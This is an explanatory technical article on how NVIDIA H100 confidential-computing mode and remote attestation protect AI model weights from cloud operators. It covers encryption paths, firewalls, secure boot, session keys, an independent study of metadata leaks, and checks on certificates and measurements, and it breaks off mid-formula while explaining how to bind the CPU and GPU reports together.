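# Confidential computing and remote attestation on NVIDIA H100-class GPUs for protecting AI model weights

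## What confidential computing protects when an AI model runs

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program's data. The processor isolates a region of memory from the rest of the system, and remote attestation lets a distant party check that this protection is on before sending anything secret. Chip makers first offered this on ordinary processors (CPUs), and in 2023 NVIDIA extended it to the H100, a data-centre GPU used to run large AI models. In principle, an AI developer can therefore run a model on hardware that others control without revealing the model to them.

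The developer wants most of all to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on any suitable hardware, without the developer's restrictions.

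### Why the weights have to be readable

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in a computer's memory. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit. A developer can keep its model weights encrypted in cloud storage and send them over an encrypted connection, so a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot run the model without the key.

To run a model, the machine has to decrypt its weights. It produces an answer by turning the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by the weights, layer after layer, and those multiplications use the actual values. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. The weights stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the model is serving requests.

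On an ordinary server, many parties can read that memory. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, a *Communications of the ACM* article about AMD's server chips, explains that processors have traditionally sorted software into rings of privilege, and that code in a more privileged ring can access everything in the less privileged ones. The operating system can therefore read the memory of any program it runs. Cloud machines usually have a further layer, the hypervisor, which lets one physical machine host several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. NIST's glossary entry *hypervisor* adds that it controls the flow of instructions between those operating systems and the hardware. A conventional hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, and so can the administrators who run it and an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Someone with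 physical access to the machine can attack the memory chips and wiring directly.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states that a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines it operates. A bug in the provider's software or a stray crash dump can also expose this memory by accident, often without leaving a trace.

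### The trusted execution environment

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, gives the standard definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Confidential computing protects data in use by doing the computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The rest of the machine can neither read nor alter a TEE's contents, and the TEE can prove what it is running.

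That description contains three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can view the data in use there. Integrity means that nobody outside can change the data or the code. A model owner needs integrity as much as confidentiality, since an altered program could send the weights to the operator. Attestation means that the hardware can produce signed evidence of what is running and in what state. The Consortium's own three core properties are data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, and it lists attestability among the features that a TEE often has. Yet its definition of confidential computing requires attestation, and a model owner who will never see the machine has little use for the other properties without proof that they hold.

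Keeping the program secret is not one of the core protections. ANSSI notes that the processor needs the initial program unencrypted to start it, so the host can read that program. A developer therefore cannot safely put its weights, or any key to them, in the software image it sends to the operator. The weights have to be sent separately in encrypted form, and the key is sent only after attestation succeeds, in a step called key release.

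Early TEEs for remote computing, especially Intel's SGX, protected a single process. Programmers had to split each application into a trusted and an untrusted part, and SGX handled memory-intensive programs poorly and didn't support GPUs. The newer approach, called a confidential VM, puts an entire virtual machine inside the TEE, including its operating system, so existing software runs unchanged. Confidential VMs are easier to use, but the owner has to trust everything inside them, and an operating system gives an attacker many more openings than a small purpose-built program.

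AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide confidential VMs on most servers. SEV-SNP, available since 2021, gives each virtual machine its own random encryption key at boot, and the memory controller uses that key to encrypt data sent from the processor to the memory chips. A table records which virtual machine owns each four-kilobyte page of memory, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages. In TDX, software called the TDX module runs in a special processor mode between the host and the guest and keeps them apart, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. TDX also encrypts the memory of the guest, which Intel calls a trust domain, and hides the contents of its registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold values during calculations.

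These designs use encryption to protect data in the memory chips, which sit outside the processor. Inside the processor the data is unencrypted, and the hardware enforces access rules that keep other software away from it. SEV-SNP's ownership table is also a form of access control. It stops a hypervisor from overwriting a page with an older copy of the page's ciphertext, which encryption alone would not prevent.

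A confidential VM also has to exchange data with the outside world, so it marks some of its memory as shared, which the hypervisor can access. Data sent to a separate device such as a GPU has normally passed through this shared memory, so software has to encrypt the weights again before sending them. The H100's own protections apply to this transfer.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and AES-GCM

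Attestation relies on standard cryptographic tools, including hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST, the US standards agency, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, or an input that yields a chosen output. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the data. When the hardware hashes a piece of firmware, a program or a group of settings, it records the result as a measurement. Any later change to the software produces a different measurement.

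A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. As NIST notes, a signature does not hide the message, so anyone who intercepts a signed list of measurements can read it.

The checker still has to confirm that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one, which it does using certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, the manufacturer's published root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's key. AMD issues certificates only for authentic AMD parts. It also derives each chip's signing key from the chip's current firmware version, so a chip running old, vulnerable firmware cannot sign as if it were up to date.

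In outline, the verifier starts an attestation by sending a fresh random number, so that it can tell a new report from a replay of an earlier one. The hardware signs its measurements together with that number and returns them. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root, and compares the measurements with the reference values it has decided to accept. Both SEV-SNP and TDX leave 64 bytes of the report for the guest to fill in. A confidential VM can put the hash of a newly created public key there, and the verifier can then encrypt a secret so that only this VM can decrypt it.

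ANSSI says a verifier must check both the hardware and the software. A valid signature from a genuine chip proves only that a TEE exists somewhere. Without a matching measurement of the code, that TEE could be running a program written to steal the secret. ANSSI adds that the software is harder to verify, because the hardware measures only what is in memory at startup. To verify the program that handles the weights, each boot stage has to check the next, and ANSSI found that no cloud provider's confidential VMs let a customer audit that whole chain.

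The H100 and the confidential VM use AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, to protect the data they exchange. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, hides the content but doesn't by itself guarantee that it arrives intact. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007) specified for NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, adds a short authentication tag to the encrypted data. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the result doesn't match the tag it received.

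### Model owner, data owner and operator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to an AI computation. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two parties. The data owner is the user, who wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The operator runs the machines and wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see the model or the user's data.

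The same TEE can protect both prompts and weights, but they take different routes, so a system can protect one and expose the other. If the cloud provider terminates a user's encrypted connection and then passes the prompt into the TEE, the provider can read the prompt, even though the weights may be safe. Conversely, a company might run its own model in a TEE to protect its users' privacy but keep an unprotected copy of the weights on its own disks.

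Who trusts whom also depends on the deployment. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) considers a bank or hospital that runs its own fine-tuned model in a public cloud. The user trusts the bank or hospital, which trusts only the hardware. If an AI developer instead installs its model in a customer's own data centre, the customer both owns the data and operates the machine. It doesn't need to hide its prompts from the machine's administrators, who are its own staff, but the TEE has to protect the developer's model from them.

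### What the attacker can do

The usual threat model for confidential computing assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. For an AI service, that includes the host, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that this is a large change for operating system developers, who used to defend against hostile programs and networks but trusted the underlying hardware. Now the host itself may try to break into the guest by feeding it malformed input, a false time or predictable "random" numbers. This threat model makes sense even if the customer does not suspect the cloud company, because the host's software is large and offers many points of attack, and each component the customer can stop trusting is one fewer to defend.

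Confidential computing does not protect against denial of service. The host still decides how much processor time and memory the confidential VM gets, and it can switch the VM off. This gap is tolerable for protecting weights, because an operator who switches off the VM learns nothing about the model.

Sources differ on whether confidential computing covers physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts simpler ones as in scope, including eavesdropping on the wiring between components, but excludes those that need long or invasive access to the chip. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. A developer whose weights run in someone else's building is therefore exposed to attacks that vendors don't promise to stop. The threat model also assumes that the chip maker and its factories are trustworthy, and that attackers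 cannot infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Researchers have repeatedly shown the second assumption to be false.

ANSSI therefore recommends confidential VMs only as an extra layer of defence. It considers them too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and advises customers who fear such attacks to find a provider they trust or use their own hardware. The Consortium aims only to make attacks too expensive or impractical, and concedes that states may judge the expense differently. These limits matter more for model weights than for most data, because a single successful extraction gives the attacker a permanent copy of the whole model.

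### Computing on encrypted data

In theory, fully homomorphic encryption would avoid much of this. It lets a server compute directly on encrypted data and return an encrypted result, so the operator never sees the data and nobody has to trust a chip to keep it secret. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique not yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed required.

Running models on encrypted prompts has become much faster since then. Themis, an open-source system for running Llama models this way (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input (roughly a paragraph) with an eight-billion-parameter model on one H100. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a similar task to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The TurboFHE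 times cover only processing the prompt, before the model generates any output. An H100 does that step in a small fraction of a second without encryption, and the largest models have many times more than eight billion parameters.

Besides being slow, this approach leaves the weights exposed in Fan and colleagues' system. The server holds them unencrypted and treats them as public, so only the user's prompt is protected. If the weights were encrypted too, the large multiplications would involve two encrypted quantities instead of one, which requires additional processing. Multiparty computation, which splits a calculation among parties so that none of them sees all the data, can conceal both the prompt and the model. It has been used to run models of about seven billion parameters, but the parties must exchange large amounts of data throughout, and some designs fail if the parties collude.

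TEEs slow models down far less. Chrapek and colleagues ran complete Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters inside SGX and TDX, and performance was less than 10% below that of an unprotected machine. The models ran only on CPUs, and four of the six authors worked at Intel, which makes the processors they tested.

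## How the H100 protects model weights in use

An H100 has its own processors, firmware and memory, and it connects to the server over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices. A confidential VM's protection covers only the CPU and the VM's own memory. When a GPU runs in its normal mode, the server's administrators can read and change its control registers and memory, so a model's weights lose their protection as soon as they reach GPU memory.

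Confidential mode (CC-On in NVIDIA's documents) extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting data passing between the VM and the GPU and blocking the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA released the feature to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available, for one GPU per VM, with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software for running programs on its GPUs. The mode requires a CPU that supports confidential VMs, because NVIDIA's driver has to run somewhere the host cannot read.

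### From the VM's memory to the arithmetic units

Software in the confidential VM decrypts the weights into the VM's private memory. The GPU would normally fetch them from there by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write a server's memory without involving the CPU.

Under SEV-SNP and TDX, the CPU lets a device reach only the pages that a confidential VM has marked as shared, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on the feature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The restriction covers every device because the operator chooses which cards go into the server, and a rogue card with access to private memory could copy all of it. NVIDIA's release notes describe the restriction as a property of the current generation of CPUs. Lifting it for a GPU that has proved its identity requires new features in both the CPU and the GPU,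 which NVIDIA offers only from its later Blackwell generation.

The weights therefore travel through a staging buffer, which is shared memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft staff, describes the transfer. The driver inside the VM encrypts a block of weights with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key that it shares with the GPU, and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. A copy engine, a GPU unit dedicated to moving data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts it and writes the weights into protected GPU memory. It also checks the authentication tag, so the transfer fails with an error if someone has altered the ciphertext on the way.

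The host can read the staging buffer, and someone with a probe on the PCIe connector can record the traffic, but both get only ciphertext. Unencrypted, this traffic can reveal a lot about a model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed AI models by intercepting memory and PCIe traffic.

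The weights and the program's instructions are plaintext in protected GPU memory, so the arithmetic units compute with the weights without further decryption. To return results, a copy engine encrypts them and writes them to the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts them inside the VM. If the whole model fits in the GPU's memory, each block of weights normally passes through the staging buffer only once, when the model loads. Prompts and answers continue to pass through it, which causes much of the slowdown in confidential-computing mode.

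Most of the memory on the card is protected. One hardware firewall blocks the CPU from accessing protected memory, and another blocks other GPUs connected over NVLink. The arithmetic units cannot read or write anything outside protected memory, so a faulty or malicious GPU program cannot leave a plaintext copy of the weights where the host could read it. Copy engines can move data in and out of protected memory, but only with encryption on. The small unprotected area holds encrypted commands and, when several GPUs work together, encrypted data passing between them.

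These barriers keep out the host but not the software inside the VM, which shares the keys and can decrypt whatever the GPU returns. The model owner has to verify that software separately.

### Plaintext weights in GPU memory

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same sealed package as the GPU chip. In its blog post introducing the feature, NVIDIA wrote that this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". The memory chips therefore hold the weights unencrypted, and the firewalls protect them by rejecting requests from outside.

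This follows from the attacks that NVIDIA set out to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as in scope, such as inserting a device into the PCIe connection or the server's memory slots to record traffic. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give opening the chip package to probe the HBM or the wiring inside the package as an example of an excluded attack. They judge this difficult, because modern packages have many dense layers, and risky, because the attacker would probably destroy the chip, but they did not test this.

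According to August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips. The notes do not mention such encryption for the H100 or for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM. AMD and Intel likewise encrypt server memory, which sits in sockets on the motherboard, where a probe is easy to attach. Leaving HBM unencrypted also avoids a loss of performance, and NVIDIA lists memory bandwidth among the things that confidential mode does not reduce.

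Many descriptions of the H100 wrongly say that it encrypts its HBM. Spheron's *Confidential GPU Computing on Cloud*, a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, claims that the H100 encrypts every write to HBM with AES-256-GCM before the data leaves the chip, and its comparison table lists the H100's memory as encrypted. NVIDIA's statements contradict this, but NVIDIA has also used loose language. Its white paper refers in passing to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which a reader could easily take to mean that the GPU encrypts its HBM.

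*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as "protected" in CPU memory, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on NVLink. Here "protected" can mean either encryption or access control. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) incorrectly states that the H100's HBM "is not" protected, overlooking the firewalls. It adds that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, describes encrypted NVLink as new in that generation but does not mention HBM encryption. The confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems correctly states that the H100 blocks direct access to its memory, runs everything inside the GPU in plaintext, and has no runtime memory encryption.

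Leaving the H100's HBM unencrypted makes little difference against an administrator who attacks through software, as long as the firewalls work, because they block the request. But someone who managed to reach the wires between the GPU chip and its HBM could record the weights themselves, rather than the ciphertext they would get if the memory were encrypted.

### Secure boot and the three security processors

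Firmware sets up the firewalls each time the GPU starts. The operator can reset the card or try to install different firmware, so the protection depends on the GPU running only NVIDIA's firmware. NVIDIA signs its firmware, and during secure boot each stage checks the signature on the next before running it. Three small processors on the chip share this work and later security tasks: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). They start in that order, according to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum whose answers Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. Some boards add a separate security chip that starts before all three and checks the FSP's firmware.

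The FSP starts running as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host. Its first instructions come from read-only memory inside the chip, which nobody can change after manufacture. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver then sends the FSP a message with the location of the GSP's initial firmware, a hash of it and a signature. The FSP starts that firmware only if the signature passes its check.

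The GSP manages the rest of the GPU. Its firmware ships with the driver, which places the files in unprotected memory for the GPU to read. The host could alter them there, but the signature check would then fail. The small program that the FSP approved copies the GSP's main software into GPU memory, checks it and starts it. The GSP then handles the driver's management requests and helps set up the encryption keys.

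SEC2 does most of its work after the GPU has started. It checks signed commands, decrypts data from the driver, and wipes memory that programs no longer need. It can decrypt but not encrypt, so it cannot send confidential messages back to the driver.

Public sources differ on which processor signs the report that a model owner checks before trusting the GPU. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA patents in which SEC2 signs it, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in a talk that the FSP does. According to an answer in a forum thread, a separate partition of the GSP signs it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct because the firmware is closed. They suspect that NVIDIA moved the task as its designs changed, and say that which processor signs does not affect security because the owner has to trust both the FSP and SEC2 anyway.

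The untrusted host turns on confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip on the card and resetting the GPU. The host could leave the mode off or choose a developer mode that disables the protections, but the GPU's signed report records which mode is active. After the weights have arrived, the host cannot expose them by turning the protections off, because changing the mode requires a reset, and the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and keys on every reset. The firmware then sets up the firewall before opening the PCIe connection.

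### Session keys and counters

The driver and the GPU must then agree on secret keys over a link that the host can watch. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and set up an encrypted session. The driver opens the session from inside the VM, and software on the GSP responds.

The session includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a number g and a large prime p, which can be public. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. The host can read both messages but cannot feasibly compute the shared result from them.

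The exchange alone would not stop the host from posing as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU. To prevent this, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and the driver uses the matching certificate to check that it has reached a genuine GPU.

The handshake produces a master secret, from which both sides derive the keys they use. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys.

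| Unit on the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk transfers between the VM and the GPU |
| GSP | 6 | Management requests and replies, small memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Data and commands for SEC2, including commands to wipe memory |

The H100 presents eight copy engines to software, which together need 32 keys (8 × 2 × 2). Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's drivers. In each pair, one key is for data going to the GPU and the other is for data coming back.

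The VM and the GPU each hold a copy of these keys while they are in use, and the hypervisor cannot read either copy. The keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. However, an attacker who breaks into the confidential VM gets the keys and any weights still in its memory. The GPU's protection is therefore only as strong as the CPU's, and Gu and colleagues list twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

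AES-GCM also needs a number called an initialization vector, which must be different for every message under the same key. Otherwise, identical data would produce identical ciphertext, and an observer could recognise repetitions. The H100 uses a 96-bit counter for this. Each channel between the driver and a copy engine has one counter per direction, which advances after every message.

The counters also prevent replay. A hostile host might save a valid encrypted message and deliver it again later to make the GPU repeat an operation or accept old data. The receiver ignores any counter value sent with the message and uses its own, which has since increased. The authentication tag therefore does not match, and the GPU rejects the message.

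A counter must never repeat a value under the same key. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit for a 96-bit counter at 2^96 − 1 messages, after which the software has to replace the key. NVIDIA's software does this automatically on a single H100, but not in the mode that joins eight of these GPUs. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes that an exhausted counter in that mode will crash the application. It also acknowledges that someone with privileged access could collect ciphertext under one long-lived key and try to break it. The user can get new keys in that mode only by shutting down and restarting the confidential VM.

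### Commands, wiping and debugging

The driver also sends commands to the GPU, and the host must not be able to forge or change them. Ordinarily, the driver writes a batch of commands into memory shared by the CPU and GPU, queues a pointer to the batch, and notifies the GPU. In confidential mode, the host can access that shared memory.

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the replacement by adding logging code to NVIDIA's main open-source driver and to a companion driver that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. The companion driver first opens a channel to SEC2 and signs its setup commands with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the shared key can produce. It doesn't encrypt these commands, because they are always the same and contain no secrets. SEC2 checks them and sets up 16 more pairs of channels, whose queues lie inside protected GPU memory. In each pair, one channel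 launches work and the other tracks its progress.

After that, the driver encrypts each batch of commands and leaves it in the staging buffer. A fixed command already stored in protected memory makes the GPU decrypt the next batch and run it. When it finishes, the GPU sends back an encrypted signal. The host still carries the messages, but it cannot read the batches or substitute its own.

The GPU has to erase the weights before anyone else uses it. When a program releases memory during a session, the driver signs a command to overwrite it, and SEC2 checks the signature and writes zeros. At the end of the session the GPU locks itself until the next reset. The firmware then wipes the memory, the processor state and the session keys, and the host cannot reach GPU memory over PCIe until the wipe is complete. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud note that the wipe happens regardless of the GPU's previous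 or next mode.

Attackers could also exploit debugging tools. Confidential mode disables the H100's performance counters, which record events inside the chip to help developers find out why a program runs slowly, because an observer could use the same data to infer what the program is doing. It also disables JTAG, a standard hardware interface for testing chips, and gives the server's management controller only basic health data about the GPU. Technicians use this controller, a small separate computer, to administer the server remotely, even while its main operating system is off, so it would otherwise be a convenient route around the hypervisor.

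Developers who need the performance counters can use CC-DevTools, a mode in which software uses the same encrypted data paths but the security protections are off. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks programs from running until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after checking its signed report. In CC-DevTools mode, the GPU starts already marked as ready, so a model owner who skips the check could load weights onto an unprotected GPU without noticing.

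### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues published the most detailed independent examination of these mechanisms among the sources described here. They used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential VM under SEV-SNP. They logged the activity of NVIDIA's open-source drivers and replaced a standard encryption library with a modified version to see when NVIDIA's closed-source software called it. They also examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator would.

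Researchers tested how much the firewall hides by reading the GPU's control registers with confidential mode off and then with it on. These registers hold the GPU's settings and status, and they appear to the host as a 16 MB window of addresses. A program read the whole window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per pass.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
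| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential computing mode on, nearly every location reads as zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an unused address. But 1,042 locations still return values. The host needs some of them to manage the card, for instance to reset it. NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not say whether any of the 1,042 reveals something sensitive, and they called on the company to explain them. The scan tested only reading, so it does not show which registers the host can change.

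The researchers then examined six routes by which data passes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management requests to the GSP, they matched the traffic to a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The driver encrypts the content of each request, but the queue and entry headers remain readable in shared memory. These headers include sequence numbers, entry sizes and markers showing which entry comes next. An observer can sometimes infer the type of request with high accuracy from the size alone. A hostile host can also change the markers, which might cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder requests, although the host cannot forge their contents.

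An observer who times requests between the driver and the GSP could also distinguish large transfers from small ones, but would learn nothing directly about their content. The study recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the two over the life of one VM (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of each request accounted for most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. These are small control transfers, and NVIDIA's documents assign bulk data such as weights to the copy engines.

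The host can also see when memory is wiped and could tamper with the signal that a wipe has finished. The driver signs its wipe commands but doesn't encrypt them, and SEC2 cannot encrypt, so its completion signal is unprotected. The H100 has a dedicated key that could encrypt the wipe commands, but the drivers in the study did not use it. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA has reserved it for a later version. The queue and status signals of SEC2's initial setup channel are also exposed, though any commands the host altered would fail the signature check. Memory error reports are encrypted, and the host can see only a pointer that moves when a new error arrives.

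These findings concern the timing, order and type of the GPU's operations, and none exposed any weights. Those details could help someone infer what kind of computation is running, which relates more to the model's architecture than to its weights, though the owner may want to hide the architecture too. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue headers and either making requests take a constant time or adding random delays.

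Weights take the sixth route, CUDA, and the study could not confirm how the protection works there. CUDA's core software is closed. The researchers saw it request keys for the copy engines and SEC2 and call encryption functions, but they could not follow the data from there. They describe the weights as passing through the staging buffer in encrypted form, but call this "reasoned speculation" based on the keys in use and on what the threat model requires. Their account agrees with NVIDIA's description, but the researchers marked both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown in their table of results.

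Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication. Their paper mentions no response from the company. They note one improvement in NVIDIA's drivers. Newer versions have separate keys for wiping, while earlier versions signed wipe commands with a key that was also used for other purposes.

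## How a remote party checks an H100 before trusting it

A model owner cannot tell remotely whether an H100 is running NVIDIA's firmware or whether the host has turned on confidential mode. Before releasing the key to its weights, the owner therefore requests signed evidence from the machine and has that evidence verified.

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines the roles in this exchange. The attester produces evidence about its own state, the verifier judges that evidence and issues a result, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to do. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on protected CPUs and GPUs, applies these roles to the H100, with the GPU as attester. The relying party here is the model owner, who loses the weights if the result is wrong. The verifier may be software the owner runs or a service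 from NVIDIA or another company.

### From the challenge to the signed report

The verifier or the relying party first generates a nonce, a random number used only once. Intel (2026), whose attestation service also handles NVIDIA GPUs, gives its length as 32 bytes. At that length, a repeat by chance is practically impossible. The GPU signs the nonce as part of its report, so an operator who has installed vulnerable firmware cannot reuse an earlier good report.

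The nonce reaches the GPU through software in the VM. According to a developer's outline on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the request goes from NVIDIA's management library to the driver and then to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. The GSP returns the signed measurements by the same route.

The GPU signs these reports with an attestation key, not the identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, so it cannot sign as though it were still running the earlier version.

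### Five certificates and a revocation check

The verifier needs proof that the attestation key belongs to an NVIDIA chip. It collects a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Supplied by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Holds the public key that checks the report's signature |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular chip and certifies its attestation key |
| Provisioner | Driver | Certifies the chip's identity key |
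| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Anchors the chain and signs itself |

The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate because the driver might be compromised. An attacker could create a root key and issue four certificates beneath it, and every signature in that chain would be mathematically correct. The verifier can detect the forgery only by comparing the chain's root with one obtained elsewhere.

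A certificate chain can be correct even if someone has stolen one of its keys. The verifier therefore queries NVIDIA through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The query includes its own nonce so that the host cannot replay a response from before the revocation. If NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, the result contains a warning, and the owner must set a policy for handling it.

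Revocation is especially important for the chip's own certificates, because their expiry dates can be too distant to protect against a leaked key. In a sample result that Intel publishes for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires on the last day of 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027.

### Comparing 64 records with NVIDIA's values

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the on-card firmware that initialises the GPU.

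To judge whether the firmware is good, the verifier needs reference values to compare with the hashes. It uses the version identifiers to download two reference manifests (RIM files) from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each manifest's signature and certificate chain in the same way as the GPU's, again supplying the root itself. It then combines the accepted values from both files into one list and compares the records with it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a result, the verifier also confirms that no record has values in both manifests.

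A mismatch means the GPU is not in an expected state, but the cause may be harmless. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the hardware's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation even though it has not been compromised. The owner should still withhold the key, since they cannot tell a repair from an attack by the mismatch alone. The operator can update the driver and try again.

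If every check succeeds, the user can set the GPU to its READY state, which lets CUDA programs run. Software inside the VM sets this state, so the state gives a remote owner no evidence that the checks passed. The owner has to rely on the signed result, or know that the VM contains software that sets the GPU to READY only after the checks pass.

### Why the CPU must attest too

The VM holds the driver, its session keys and the decrypted weights, but the GPU's report does not cover the VM. NVIDIA lists 31 fields for each GPU in the current version of its result format, covering the nonce, the certificates, both manifests, the chip's identity and its debug state. No field identifies the VM that the GPU serves or shows that the VM is confidential.

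An operator could present a genuine report from an H100 while running the driver in an ordinary VM, whose memory the hypervisor can read. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, notes that without attestation an attacker could alter the program before loading it. Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and recommends attesting both the GPU and the VM.

TDX records a measurement of the VM's initial contents and has four more registers for measurements made as the VM starts and runs, so a verifier can check the VM's software. TDX also reports whether the VM is in debug mode, which lets the host read the VM's private memory. A verifier that checked only for a genuine Intel signature would accept a VM in debug mode.

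The report's signer varies between clouds. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says the signature comes from either dedicated hardware or a virtual TPM, depending on the technology. A virtual TPM is a software imitation of the security chip that records how a computer started. An owner who doesn't want to trust the cloud provider has to find out who controls the virtual TPM.

### Tying the two reports together

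A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report can come from different machines. Suppose an operator runs an approved confidential VM on a server whose GPU has its protections off, and keeps a properly configured H100 on another server to answer challenges. The owner receives a valid report from each server and releases the key. If the VM does not check its own GPU, it then loads the weights onto the unprotected GPU.

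Sending the same nonce to both devices does not prevent this, because the operator can forward it to both servers. The nonce shows that both reports are new, but not that the devices are connected.

One solution uses the 64 bytes that a confidential VM can fill in itself in the CPU's report. A GPU report is too long to fit, but its hash is not. The VM could, for example, compute

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ VM's public key ‖ GPU report),

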